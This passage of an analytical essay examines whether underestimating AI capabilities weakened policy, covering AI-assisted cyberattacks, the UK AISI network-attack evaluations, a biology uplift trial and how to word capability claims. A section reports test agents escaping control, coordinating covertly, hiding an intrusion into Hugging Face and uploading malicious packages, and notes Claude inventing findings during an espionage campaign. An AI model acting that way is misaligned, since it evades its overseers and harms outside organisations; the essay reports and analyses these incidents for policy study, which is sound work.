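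Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, was less careful. *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* quotes him saying that the notion of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI) had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong". The article objects that people were using this to plan as if AGI were decades away. *GPT-5 the reverse DeepSeek moment* claims that Washington was quickly deciding that AI wouldn't improve much. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* warns that preparing for powerful AI would now seem less urgent to policymakers.

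Sacks was right that competitors would stay close, but his observations don't show how fast models were improving, since close competitors can all improve quickly. By May 2026, models from two companies had completed the same simulated cyberattack, which no model had done before that April. Anyone who took his observations to mean that progress had stalled was therefore wrong. His post and Krishnan's remark are also weak examples of underclaiming, because they were mainly about future AI and underclaiming concerns existing systems.

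Earlier hype caused much of the disappointment. In January 2025 Sam Altman had written that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reported that by August he was calling the term unhelpful. An official could have concluded that summer that AI had stalled without hearing it from a sceptical professor. Overclaiming can lead people to underestimate AI when a product doesn't live up to its publicity.

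### An espionage campaign that outsiders couldn't check

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attacks had succeeded. It estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Anthropic also reported that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its work.

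Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate freely available models out of existence. When the US senator Chris Murphy took the incident seriously, LeCun told him that people who wanted to control regulation were playing him. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* also quotes security specialists with a more substantial complaint, that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them. Reports of this kind normally include them, and the security firm Volexity had done so a month earlier, when it reported that a different group was probably using language models.

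Other experts doubted how independently Claude had worked, but not that the campaign had happened. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor, described a hybrid in which AI did the repetitive work and people supervised the critical decisions. Seun Ajao, a lecturer in AI, thought the account plausible but probably overstated, and said it should still cause concern. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University, called the attacks trivial but found it frightening that AI had largely coordinated them.

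Anthropic's figures suggest that much of this disagreement is about the word "autonomous". In one part of the campaign, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operators for two to ten minutes. The operators therefore did at most 14% of the work by time (ten minutes to Claude's one hour), but they used those minutes to decide whether to break in. Claude could have done nearly all the work while people kept control of the operation, which is close to what Mitrokotsa describes.

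LeCun's reply to Murphy is a clear case of an expert urging a legislator to disregard a warning about AI. His suspicion about Anthropic's motives was reasonable, but it couldn't show that the campaign hadn't happened. The missing technical traces were a better reason for doubt, but they justified asking Anthropic for more evidence, not assuming that models couldn't do such things. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, notes that respected experts were already urging defenders to invest.

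### The simulated network attack

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released it to only a few companies because of its hacking ability. This time a government body, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), could test the claims. It has measured models' cyber abilities since 2023. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to complete it. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos. The table also includes "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment.

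| Model | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 attempts | not completed |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

AISI acknowledged that the models in these tests started with access to the network, faced no defenders, and weren't penalized for setting off alarms. It therefore concluded in April that Mythos could attack at least small, poorly defended company networks once someone had gained access, but it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI also warned that Mythos's failure on "Cooling Tower" didn't necessarily show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck on the ordinary computers before reaching that equipment.

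Some commentators had dismissed the alarm almost immediately. The day after the announcement, Marcus, who hadn't been able to use the model, argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that Anthropic had tested the model with a layer of protection switched off, that freely available models could already do some of the same things, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models. He felt that "we were played".

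The first of these points resembles AISI's own caveat. Whether the third is right depends on the measure. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps of "The Last Ones" and the April version of Mythos averaged 22, which looks incremental. But an attacker who stops at step 22 hasn't taken over the network, and only Mythos, of these two models, ever reached step 32.

In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Cal Newport describes Mythos's score of 83.1% on a cybersecurity benchmark, up from 66.6% for Opus 4.6, as solid incremental progress. The failure rate also fell by nearly half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. Neither description is false, but a reader who hears only "incremental" won't expect a model to start finishing attacks that earlier models couldn't.

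Steady progress can still be dangerous. In *The AI security landscape*, the industry's Frontier Model Forum testified that today's cyber abilities followed a long-standing trend and also posed credible risks to critical infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes a related argument from sceptics, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on several cyber benchmarks and its release caused no catastrophe. This is evidence against the most alarming predictions, but the absence of a catastrophe may also be due to the model's safeguards, or to attackers not having learned to use it yet.

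### "Misplaced panic"

In May 2026 METR added Mythos to its chart of time horizons, and many people reacted with alarm. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus replied that the chart covers only software tasks and counts a model as successful if it completes a task half the time. He argued that unreliability was still these systems' main weakness, that the trend might not continue, and that much of the recent progress might come from conventional software tools connected to the models. He also called Mythos "awfully good at coding relative to its predecessors".

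Marcus was writing about METR's software chart, not about hacking, so AISI's results don't refute him. But applying his argument to cyberattacks would have been a mistake. AISI's time horizons use an 80% success rate, and they had also been growing quickly. The newer Mythos was reliable on AISI's six longest tasks, each of at least eight hours, completing all of them on every attempt, although six tasks are a small sample.

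Reliability also matters less to an attacker than to a customer. A company can't run its payroll with a program that works three times in ten. But an attacker with the same 30% chance against each of five targets would have about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of breaking into at least one, if the attempts were independent. Real attempts aren't independent, and a failed one may alert the defenders, but an attack can still be worthwhile at a success rate that would make a product useless.

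### Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack it. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, recounts what an OpenAI disclosure and a much longer report by outside investigators from METR revealed in late August. About 1,200 agents had communicated through message boards they weren't supposed to have, planned the intrusion together and tried to hide it. METR counted about 700 that took part in the attack.

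Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their agents had also hacked outside organisations, four in Anthropic's case and one in Meta's. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had reached RubyGems, which distributes code to programmers. The researchers who discovered this said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages, while OpenAI called the agents' actions benign.

These incidents settle some of the earlier doubts. AISI's simulated network had no defenders, but the attack on Hugging Face hit a real company. In November 2025 critics had complained that only Anthropic could see the evidence, but METR, which is outside OpenAI, examined the Hugging Face attack. The incidents don't confirm how much Claude did in 2025, or show that a model could shut down a power grid, which Marcus had said was not an immediate threat.

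They also show that an AI company's own agents can attack someone by mistake. AISI's tests didn't measure this, because AISI had instructed the models to attack. An official could have read the results correctly and still prepared only for criminals using AI.

### What governments did

The most important American decision came before any of these doubts. President Biden had ordered AI companies to test new models for safety and share the results with the government before release. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Three days later he issued his own order on "removing barriers" to American leadership in AI. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, this effectively ended the testing requirements. GPT-5 came out more than six months later, so disappointment with it can't explain the decision.

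The administration also considered AI important. In January 2026, Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026) reported that Sacks equated calls for more safety measures with deliberately giving up the race for AI dominance. This implies that he thought AI was powerful enough to be worth racing for. Sacks also doubted that AI would soon become superintelligent, but he opposed the rules because of competition.

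Officials who expected rapid progress also left much undone. For *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (March 2025), Klein interviewed Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI and took seriously the idea that AGI was approaching. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in *The AGI Mythology* that belief in AGI gives governments an excuse to do nothing, because the race to build it seems to have its own momentum. It accuses both the Biden and Trump administrations of using investment, executive power and inaction to help American companies win. The accusation is a little unfair to Biden, whose executive order required testing, but it shows that confidence in AI's power can discourage regulation as well as encourage it.

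The White House changed course after Mythos. Platformer reports that the government came to see the model as a national security risk, and that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120. Officials seem to have changed what they did because they believed a particular model was dangerous, whereas a general belief in AI's importance had not had that effect. This is the best support in the episode for the idea that doubting AI's abilities could delay action.

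But the White House's intervention also counts against the idea that sceptics have much influence, since it came after Marcus and Newport had publicly called the alarm about Mythos exaggerated. Officials may have ignored them, never read them, or trusted the government's own experts instead.

In Britain, AISI tests models partly to help the government prepare, and the National Cyber Security Centre advises businesses. But AISI still underestimated how quickly models were improving. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut this to 4.7 months, and then Mythos and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded the faster trend. An official who relied on the November estimate would have expected task length to increase by a factor of 2.8 over a year, compared with 5.9 under the February estimate. This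 could happen without anyone downplaying the models, because the measurements were difficult and the models were improving quickly.

Many organisations were also unprepared for reasons that have little to do with AI. After testing Mythos, AISI recommended regular security updates, strict access controls and good activity logs, which are sensible whether or not an attacker uses AI. One security professional quoted in The Stack complained that most organisations can't even get people to choose decent passwords or update the servers they know about. A company that had ignored such advice for ten years probably wouldn't have started following it just because an expert took language models more seriously.

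### Whether the left is missing the debate

In February 2026 the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans criticized the left for dismissing AI. In Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, he quotes The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and N+1, which all describe language models as machines that only recombine text or predict words. He argues that people who accept this description think they already know what AI can do, so they wait for the financial bubble to burst instead of preparing or regulating. N+1 had predicted in autumn 2025 that progress would stall, weeks before several much better models came out. Meanwhile, he says, the right sets the terms of the debate.

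Kagan-Kans traces this partly to universities. Researchers who expect fast progress tend to join companies, which have the computers they need, so those who stay are more sceptical. Peer review is also slow, so academic papers lag behind the latest models. People on the left who trust professors but not companies then hear only one side. This is a plausible account of how underclaiming might spread, though he supports it with interviews rather than statistics.

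His argument is weaker on policy. He concedes that left-leaning politicians take AI more seriously than the writers do. The Biden administration did so in its last years, and Senator Bernie Sanders complained that Congress was paying too little attention to it. Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress, told him that constituents bring up worries about what AI can do. If legislators listen to constituents more than to magazines, the magazines' mistakes may have little effect on the law.

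Brian Merchant, a critic of the technology industry, replied in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. Polls show that more Americans are concerned about AI than enthusiastic, and local coalitions have often succeeded in blocking data centres. Majorities in states such as New York, Colorado and California have supported laws to restrain AI. The public widely supported the actors and screenwriters who struck in 2023 partly to stop studios from using AI against them. Merchant suspects that the people who accuse the left of ignorance want to change the subject. In a discussion at the Carnegie Endowment, he also said that he wouldn't call AI useless and that it can write decent code.

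Merchant and Kagan-Kans measure success differently. Merchant shows that the left has won support for limits on data centres and on AI at work, and a union can win such limits without knowing how well a model can hack. Kagan-Kans asks whether anyone on the left is preparing for much more capable systems, and a law against automated firing doesn't protect a hospital's computers from being hacked by one.

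Catherine Bracy's group, TechEquity, leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning organisations in California. In *The Critics are Right*, she calls Merchant's reply persuasive but mostly agrees with Kagan-Kans. She writes that anyone working on AI policy on the left has to admit that dismissing the technology is common there. Her coalition assumes that AI will have profound effects, and it has made progress in California. She attributes much of the left's success with the public to the industry's bad behaviour, and she thinks progressives can't offer an attractive vision of the future if they have already conceded that AI is unimportant.

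Bracy's account supports the premise that underclaiming is common, at least among the people she works with. It supports the premise about policy less strongly, because she describes a movement that is bad at persuading the public, and she doesn't name a bill that failed because its supporters thought AI was weak.

### Whether hype made governments want AI more

Marcus thinks exaggeration did the damage. *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* argues that people who warned that AGI was near wanted to slow AI down but gave its makers free publicity. The White House came to believe that language models were critical to the nation's survival. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones with no human in control, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned to OpenAI, which signed a contract with what Marcus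 calls weak limits. He fears that governments will now use unreliable AI in war and that many people could die.

Bowman worries that officials will fail to prepare for AI if they hear too little about what it can do, while Marcus worries that hearing too much will make them rush to use it. Both concerns could apply to the same government, which might want AI for its army but neglect to protect its hospitals from AI-enabled cyberattacks.

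However, Marcus gives little evidence for his claim that Hegseth was aggressive "perhaps in part because of the hype". A defence department might want a model because its staff have found it useful, or might object to any supplier deciding how the military uses its product. To support Marcus's explanation, someone would need to show that officials repeated the predictions of imminent AGI when they made the decision.

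The essay also contains an example of the error Bowman describes. Marcus reprints a passage from summer 2025 in which he was "hard-pressed" to find any field where language models act without human intervention. Less than a year later, Mythos completed a 32-step attack by itself. Despite his doubts, Marcus thinks society should work much harder on AI safety even if it has ten or twenty years, and he concluded from the Mythos announcement that regulation needed to be put in order. An official who followed his advice would therefore have prepared, even while underestimating the models.

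### Opposed reactions in autumn 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the companies were gambling with people's lives. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10%. In The Nation on 14 September, Futrelle linked these warnings to the summer's hacks and called for aggressive regulation. In February, Kagan-Kans had accused The Nation, among other magazines, of dismissing AI. Futrelle doesn't speak for the magazine's other writers, but his article shows that left-wing opinion varied and that recent incidents could strengthen the case for taking AI seriously.

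An essay in Prospect took nearly the opposite view of the same resignation. It questions why so many people treated a junior researcher's opinion as expert knowledge, and argues that the industry has taught the public to be impressed by its warnings. In the essay, Bender complains that journalists either ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box". Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, fears that regulating a "future fantasy" will distract from governing the technology that exists.

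The two articles disagree much more about extinction than about hacking. Prospect also accepts that AI could disrupt essential internet services, though it describes this as a danger "in the hands of malign actors". Nobody with bad intentions directed the attack on Hugging Face, so that description leaves out part of the present danger. Regulators could require companies to contain agents during tests without taking a position on whether AI will kill everyone.

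Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* predicts that AI will probably be an expensive disappointment, but also names cyberattacks as one of two urgent hazards. It suggests that the political turning point could be an attack like WannaCry, the malicious software that disrupted British hospitals in 2017. Someone can therefore doubt that AI will transform the world and still want governments to prepare for what it can already do.

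### What would show that doubt changed a decision

Krishnan's remark comes closest to the evidence the premise needs, since he was a White House adviser and declared that imminent AGI had been disproved. But the administration had already removed the testing requirements by then and kept giving competition as its reason. The disappointment with GPT-5 may have given officials a convenient argument for a policy they already preferred. *GPT-5 the reverse DeepSeek moment* suggests the same, blaming people in Washington who mainly wanted American companies to win market share. Disbelief may have contributed, but it was at most one cause among several.

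Documents could show whether doubts about AI progress caused a government to be unprepared or only served as an excuse. Suppose an agency planned in July 2025 to hire 20 people to test models for hacking ability, then cancelled the plan in September, writing in a memo that progress had stalled. The memo would show that doubt affected a decision. It would directly support Bowman's premise if it cited a researcher who had misdescribed current models. A memo that cited only the disappointing launch of GPT-5 would show that low expectations did harm, but not that underclaiming did.

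Researchers could also ask legislators what they think current models can do, repeat the questions after an event such as the Mythos tests, and compare the answers with how the legislators vote. If those who underestimate the models are no less likely than their colleagues to support testing or security spending, other motives probably matter more than underestimation. In an experiment, researchers could give one group of legislative staff an accurate summary of AISI's results and another group the same summary with a sceptic's comment, then ask each group how much it would spend on cyber defence.

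A smaller test would be to check whether Senator Murphy dropped a proposal, or stopped asking about AI and hacking, after LeCun, a leading scientist, told him he was being played. Bracy still lists Murphy among the politicians who write thoughtfully about AI, which suggests he didn't lose interest. But she is referring to his essays on human dignity, not to anything he did about cyberattacks.

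## How to word a claim about a changing technology

An adviser has only a few sentences to tell a senator what AI models can do, and newer models may appear before the senator acts. A randomised trial published in February 2026 shows how hard this is. It tested whether models help novices with the laboratory work involved in making a virus, and a careless reader could report its results as proof that AI is harmless or as a sign that it is dangerous.

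### Nine successes among 153 people

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people from the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, with little or no experience of laboratory biology. The participants worked alone on five tasks in a well-equipped laboratory, in four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Three tasks formed the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and getting cells to produce a harmless virus. Nobody told the participants which methods or materials to use.

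The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The researchers wanted to measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model's help.

Only nine people completed the core sequence: five of those with the internet alone (6.6%) and four of those with models (5.2%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, points out in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. If two more people with models had succeeded, their group would have had the higher success rate, 7.8% compared with 6.6%.

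Other measures favoured the models. About 69% of the people who had them grew the cells, compared with 55% of the others, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues later combined all the tasks in one analysis. It estimated that models make success 1.42 times as likely on a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that they help at all was 85.5%. This analysis deserves less weight than the main comparison, which the researchers had chosen before the trial began.

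### Three headlines

The headline "AI can't help amateurs make viruses" would underclaim, because the trial's failure to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. If models had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The headline also applies a result about models from mid-2025 to all AI, including untested models.

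"AI makes amateurs 40% better at making viruses" would overclaim. The estimate of 1.42 is for a typical single task, and its interval includes both no effect and worse performance. Making a virus requires the full sequence of tasks, on which the people with models did slightly worse than those without.

An accurate headline might be "Mid-2025 AI gave novices no clear advantage in virus lab trial, but a modest one is possible". It includes the date of the models and who used them, and it allows for an effect that the trial could have missed. The first sentence of the article should give the counts, four of 77 and five of 76, so that readers can see how small the numbers behind the main result are.

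Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* comes close to this. It reports that models "provided no significant uplift", gives the counts, and adds that four models with better biological abilities had appeared by the time the results came out. Its weakness is the word "significant", which statisticians use to mean that chance could not easily explain a difference. Most readers will take "no significant uplift" to mean that any benefit was unimportant.

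The researchers conclude in their abstract that the models "did not substantially increase" how many novices completed complex procedures. That describes what happened to these 153 people, but the interval for the main result is also consistent with the models having raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%, which most people would call substantial. Active Site is more careful in its summary, saying only that the result gives "some confidence" that there was no large effect.

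### Bowman's rule for reporting failures

Bowman proposed a rule of thumb for papers that describe a model's failure on a test. The authors should make clear:

1. what kind of model failed;
2. whether it is significantly less capable than the best current systems in the field;
3. whether someone deliberately set up the test to trick that model or one like it.

He modelled this on the "Bender Rule", named after Emily Bender, which asks NLP researchers to name the language they studied. Following either rule takes a sentence or two and prevents readers from assuming that a result is more general than it is.

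Hong and colleagues pass easily. They name the models, which were among the best available that summer, and say they chose them for their high scores on biology tests. They did nothing to trick the models, and leaving out the filters made it easier to get help from them. But the answer to Bowman's second question changed while they were preparing the paper, because the models were at the frontier during the trial and behind it by publication. An author therefore needs to give the date of testing as well as a comparison with "current" systems.

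Bowman deliberately did not ask the same of successes. Developers try to preserve the last model's successes in each new one, but not its failures, so an old success probably still holds even though an old failure may not.

This is a good reason to worry less about how old a success is, but not about how it was achieved. Microsoft's translation system did match human ratings in 2018, but on a test that made its mistakes hard to see. Readers need to know when a success came from a test that was easier than the actual job, just as they need to know when a failure came from a trick test.

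Bowman wrote the rule with benchmarks in mind, where a model usually answers hundreds or thousands of questions. The rule doesn't cover how many attempts the model had or how hard anyone tried to get a good answer out of it, and both matter more than trickery in the biology trial.

### What a failed test leaves open

If a model completes a task, and chance or a leaked answer can't explain it, then the model can do the task under those conditions. A failure shows only that one combination of model, instructions, tools and user didn't work. A different prompt, a calculator or more time might have helped. A failed test is therefore weak evidence of a model's limits unless the testers worked hard to get the model to succeed.

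The participants in the biology trial seem not to have gotten everything they could from the models. Everyone had four hours of training in using them. Models can comment on a photograph of an experiment, but 40% of the people who had them never uploaded a picture. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. In an article for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, writes that such trials measure a model's abilities combined with people's skill at using it, and that many people may be slow to learn.

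Results from a virology test also suggest that people can get much less from a model than it can provide. According to Hindustan Times, leading experts answered an average of 22% of the questions correctly and novices with models answered 28%, while recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. The novices may have used weaker models than these, so the figures don't show exactly how much of their models' ability went unused.

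Yet the people who used the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least, so poor elicitation can't simply mean people asked too few questions. They may have asked the wrong ones, or the models may have given bad answers.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report finding many bad answers when they and a colleague went back to the participants' chats and notebooks. In the DNA task, participants first had to choose the right pieces from a set, which can be done on a computer without any lab work. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having requested the right materials, but many had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. According to their notebooks, only 33 used the right pieces in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used a suitable method. Twelve people succeeded, so the success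 rate for the hands-on work could be as high as 12 in 29 (41%), rather than the 12 in 56 (21%) implied by the original count.

Better models should help if wrong advice was a large part of the obstacle in the trial, but they might not help much if the main obstacle was poor manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. They can't show that the people who chose the wrong pieces would otherwise have succeeded, and nobody has yet published a repeat of the trial with the newer models.

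Elicitation can also become an excuse, because someone who believes a model can do anything can always blame a failure on the prompt. Whether that excuse holds depends on what the claim is about. If novices can't get useful help from a model, then it doesn't help novices, however capable it is, and Hong and colleagues measured this directly. A claim about what the model could do for a skilled user, or for the same novice after a year of practice, needs a different test, which is why the accurate headline includes the word "novices".

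### Zero out of ten

Small numbers leave room for surprisingly large effects. Suppose that a model attempts a task ten times and fails every time. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of ten failures is (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

A model that succeeds about a quarter of the time would fail every attempt in one of every 20 tests of ten attempts each. At 95% confidence, zero successes in ten attempts rules out only success rates above 26%. Ruling out rates above 5% would require 59 failures in a row, and ruling out rates above 1% would require 299.

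Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with any true rate from about 7% to 65%. The lower limit is the rate at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would. (This interval splits the 5% between its two ends. If the calculation for zero out of ten did the same, its limit would be 31% instead of 26%.)

In the UK government's test of a simulated network attack, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in none of ten attempts and the first version of Mythos succeeded in three of ten. If the models had been equally good, Mythos would still have had all three successes about 11% of the time. The counts alone are therefore weak evidence that Mythos was better, though it also got further on average.

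The same applies to the biology trial, despite its 153 participants, because so few of them succeeded. Hong and colleagues' method for such intervals gives a range of about 2% to 13% for the true success rate with models, and about 3% to 14% without them.

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent. If a tester gives a model the same bad prompt ten times, it may fail every time for the same reason, and the tester learns little more from ten failures than from one. Running the test more often narrows the interval but doesn't make up for poor elicitation.

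A writer who has room for one number should therefore say how many attempts were made. "Failed in all ten attempts" takes little more space than "cannot", and it lets the reader judge how much the test could have missed.

### How quickly a claim ages

Even a well-worded claim becomes less useful as models improve. If an ability doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) over a delay of t months. The table applies this formula to the time horizons discussed earlier, using the recent doubling time of about four months and the older one of about seven.

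| Delay between testing and reading | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 18 months | 23-fold | 5.9-fold |

If a model can complete one-hour tasks when researchers test it, its successors may complete eight-hour tasks by the time a paper appears a year later. Hong and colleagues published only six months after their trial ended, but Righetti counted four new frontier models released during the trial. Participants got GPT-5 as soon as it was released, about two weeks before the trial ended.

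Time horizons are measured mostly on software tasks, so they don't justify multiplying the biology results by eight. But performance in biology has also improved. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many of the older test questions no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real risks.

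The simplest way to keep a claim from going out of date is to say when the models were current and use the past tense, as in "Mid-2025 models gave novices no clear advantage." The present-tense version, "AI gives novices no clear advantage," could become false the day a new product launches, without anyone noticing. An official who needs to know about today's models needs more than the past tense, so the writer should add what has changed since the test and in which direction, and admit that nobody has measured by how much. In this case, newer models seem to give better advice, and a follow-up trial planned for later in 2026 should show whether that helps novices in the laboratory.

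### Whether scientists should accept claims at all

Choosing a headline means deciding how much evidence is enough, and philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether that is a scientist's job. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid it, and that it requires value judgements. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a scientific claim is called inductive risk.

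Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. The same hypothesis may matter to many people for whom a mistake would have very different consequences, so no single standard of evidence would suit them all. Rudner had anticipated a reply like this, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 70% has accepted the claim that the probability is 70%. Jeffrey denied that holding a degree of belief requires accepting any such claim.

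The biology trial partly supports each of them. The figure of 85.5% is the kind of statement Jeffrey wanted and is far more useful to an official than "not significant". But Hong and colleagues first had to make choices, some of which determined which mistakes were more likely. They designed the trial to have a 5% chance of declaring an effect that didn't exist and a 10% chance of missing a rise in the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%. Those conventional choices put more weight on avoiding a false alarm than on avoiding a miss, which is sensible for a company selling a new drug but may be the wrong way round for someone worried about biological weapons. Because far fewer people succeeded than expected, the actual chance of missing a doubling of the odds was about 64%.

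Jeffrey's approach seems better for reporting results, as long as the researchers also explain the choices behind the probability. But not everyone can use it. A newspaper can print a probability in the article, but the headline still has to suggest one conclusion or another, and a company must either release a model or hold it back.

### When the probability is high enough to act

Once someone has a probability, a simple rule connects it to a decision. Let p be the probability that a danger is real, C(false alarm) the cost of taking a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary, and C(miss) the extra loss from failing to take one that was needed. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C(false alarm), and the expected cost of not acting is p × C(miss). Acting is cheaper when

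p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

Suppose that a government is deciding whether to require a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions, and that it would want the filter if models at least double novices' chances on a typical laboratory task. Hong and colleagues don't give the probability of a doubling, but a bell curve fitted to the logarithm of their estimate puts it at about 13%. (The same curve gives an 85% chance that models help at all, very close to their own figure.)

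In an example with invented figures, an unnecessary filter costs $10 million, mostly because it annoys scientists who ask innocent questions, and the lack of a needed one costs the public $190 million. The threshold is then 10 / (10 + 190), or 5%, and the government should require the filter even though the trial found no significant effect.

A company may look at the same evidence and reach the opposite decision. If it would have to pay for the filter but would bear only $40 million of the loss, its threshold is 10 / (10 + 40), or 20%, so it wouldn't install the filter voluntarily. The two sides agree about what models can do but disagree about the filter. This gives the company a reason to describe the evidence as weaker than it is, and its opponents a reason to describe it as stronger. Neither would need to misstate the evidence if both published their costs.

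Numbers that anyone trusts are hard to find. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts for the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but a quarter said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more. Someone who believes 1% should take a precaution that would prevent the outbreak if a miss would be more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm, while for someone who believes 0.005%, it would have to be about 20,000 times as bad.

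The trial helped narrow this disagreement. When 65 of the 77 answered again after learning its results and one another's forecasts, their estimates were closer together and the median had fallen to 0.2%. They also gave estimates for a case in which a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, and the median rose to 0.7%.

### Erring on the side of least drama

Scientists may lean in one direction even when they try not to. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) concluded that climate scientists had underestimated several key features of global warming, particularly in the assessments of the UN's climate panel, and had overestimated others less often, although sceptics of climate change often accuse them of alarmism. Brysse and colleagues called this bias "erring on the side of least drama" and suggested that it came from scientific norms such as restraint,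 scepticism and moderation. Their examples include predictions about ozone loss over the Arctic and the possible break-up of the West Antarctic ice sheet.

Scientific American's *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change* describes how a committee can produce this bias without anyone intending to. Suppose most scientists think a quantity lies between 1 and 10, while a few think it could be as high as 100. Everyone agrees that it could be between 1 and 10, so a report limited to what everyone accepts will give that range and leave out the possibility of 100.

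A researcher who writes that models "don't really understand" may feel that she is being careful, just as a climate scientist does when he leaves out the worst case. In both cases, the cautious wording can make other people less careful about a danger.

But some AI researchers work for companies that gain when a result sounds dramatic, a pressure most climate scientists don't face. AI researchers' forecasts have also been both too high and too low. Parry and colleagues found that the median forecast for the biology trial was a success rate of 12% without models and 27% with them, far above the actual 6.6% and 5.2%. The virologists among the forecasters knew the most about the work but were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. Raising the experts' estimates slightly to correct for least drama would have made them less accurate.

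So the climate research is a reason to check for a bias towards understatement in AI, but it can't show that there is one. The better remedy is to report the whole range of experts' opinions, including how many hold the extreme ones, instead of only what they all agree on. This works whichever way the experts lean.

### "Cannot rule out"

AI companies have begun to say that they can no longer rule out a risk, which sounds like the opposite of choosing the least dramatic wording. Hindustan Times reports that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safety measures because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons.

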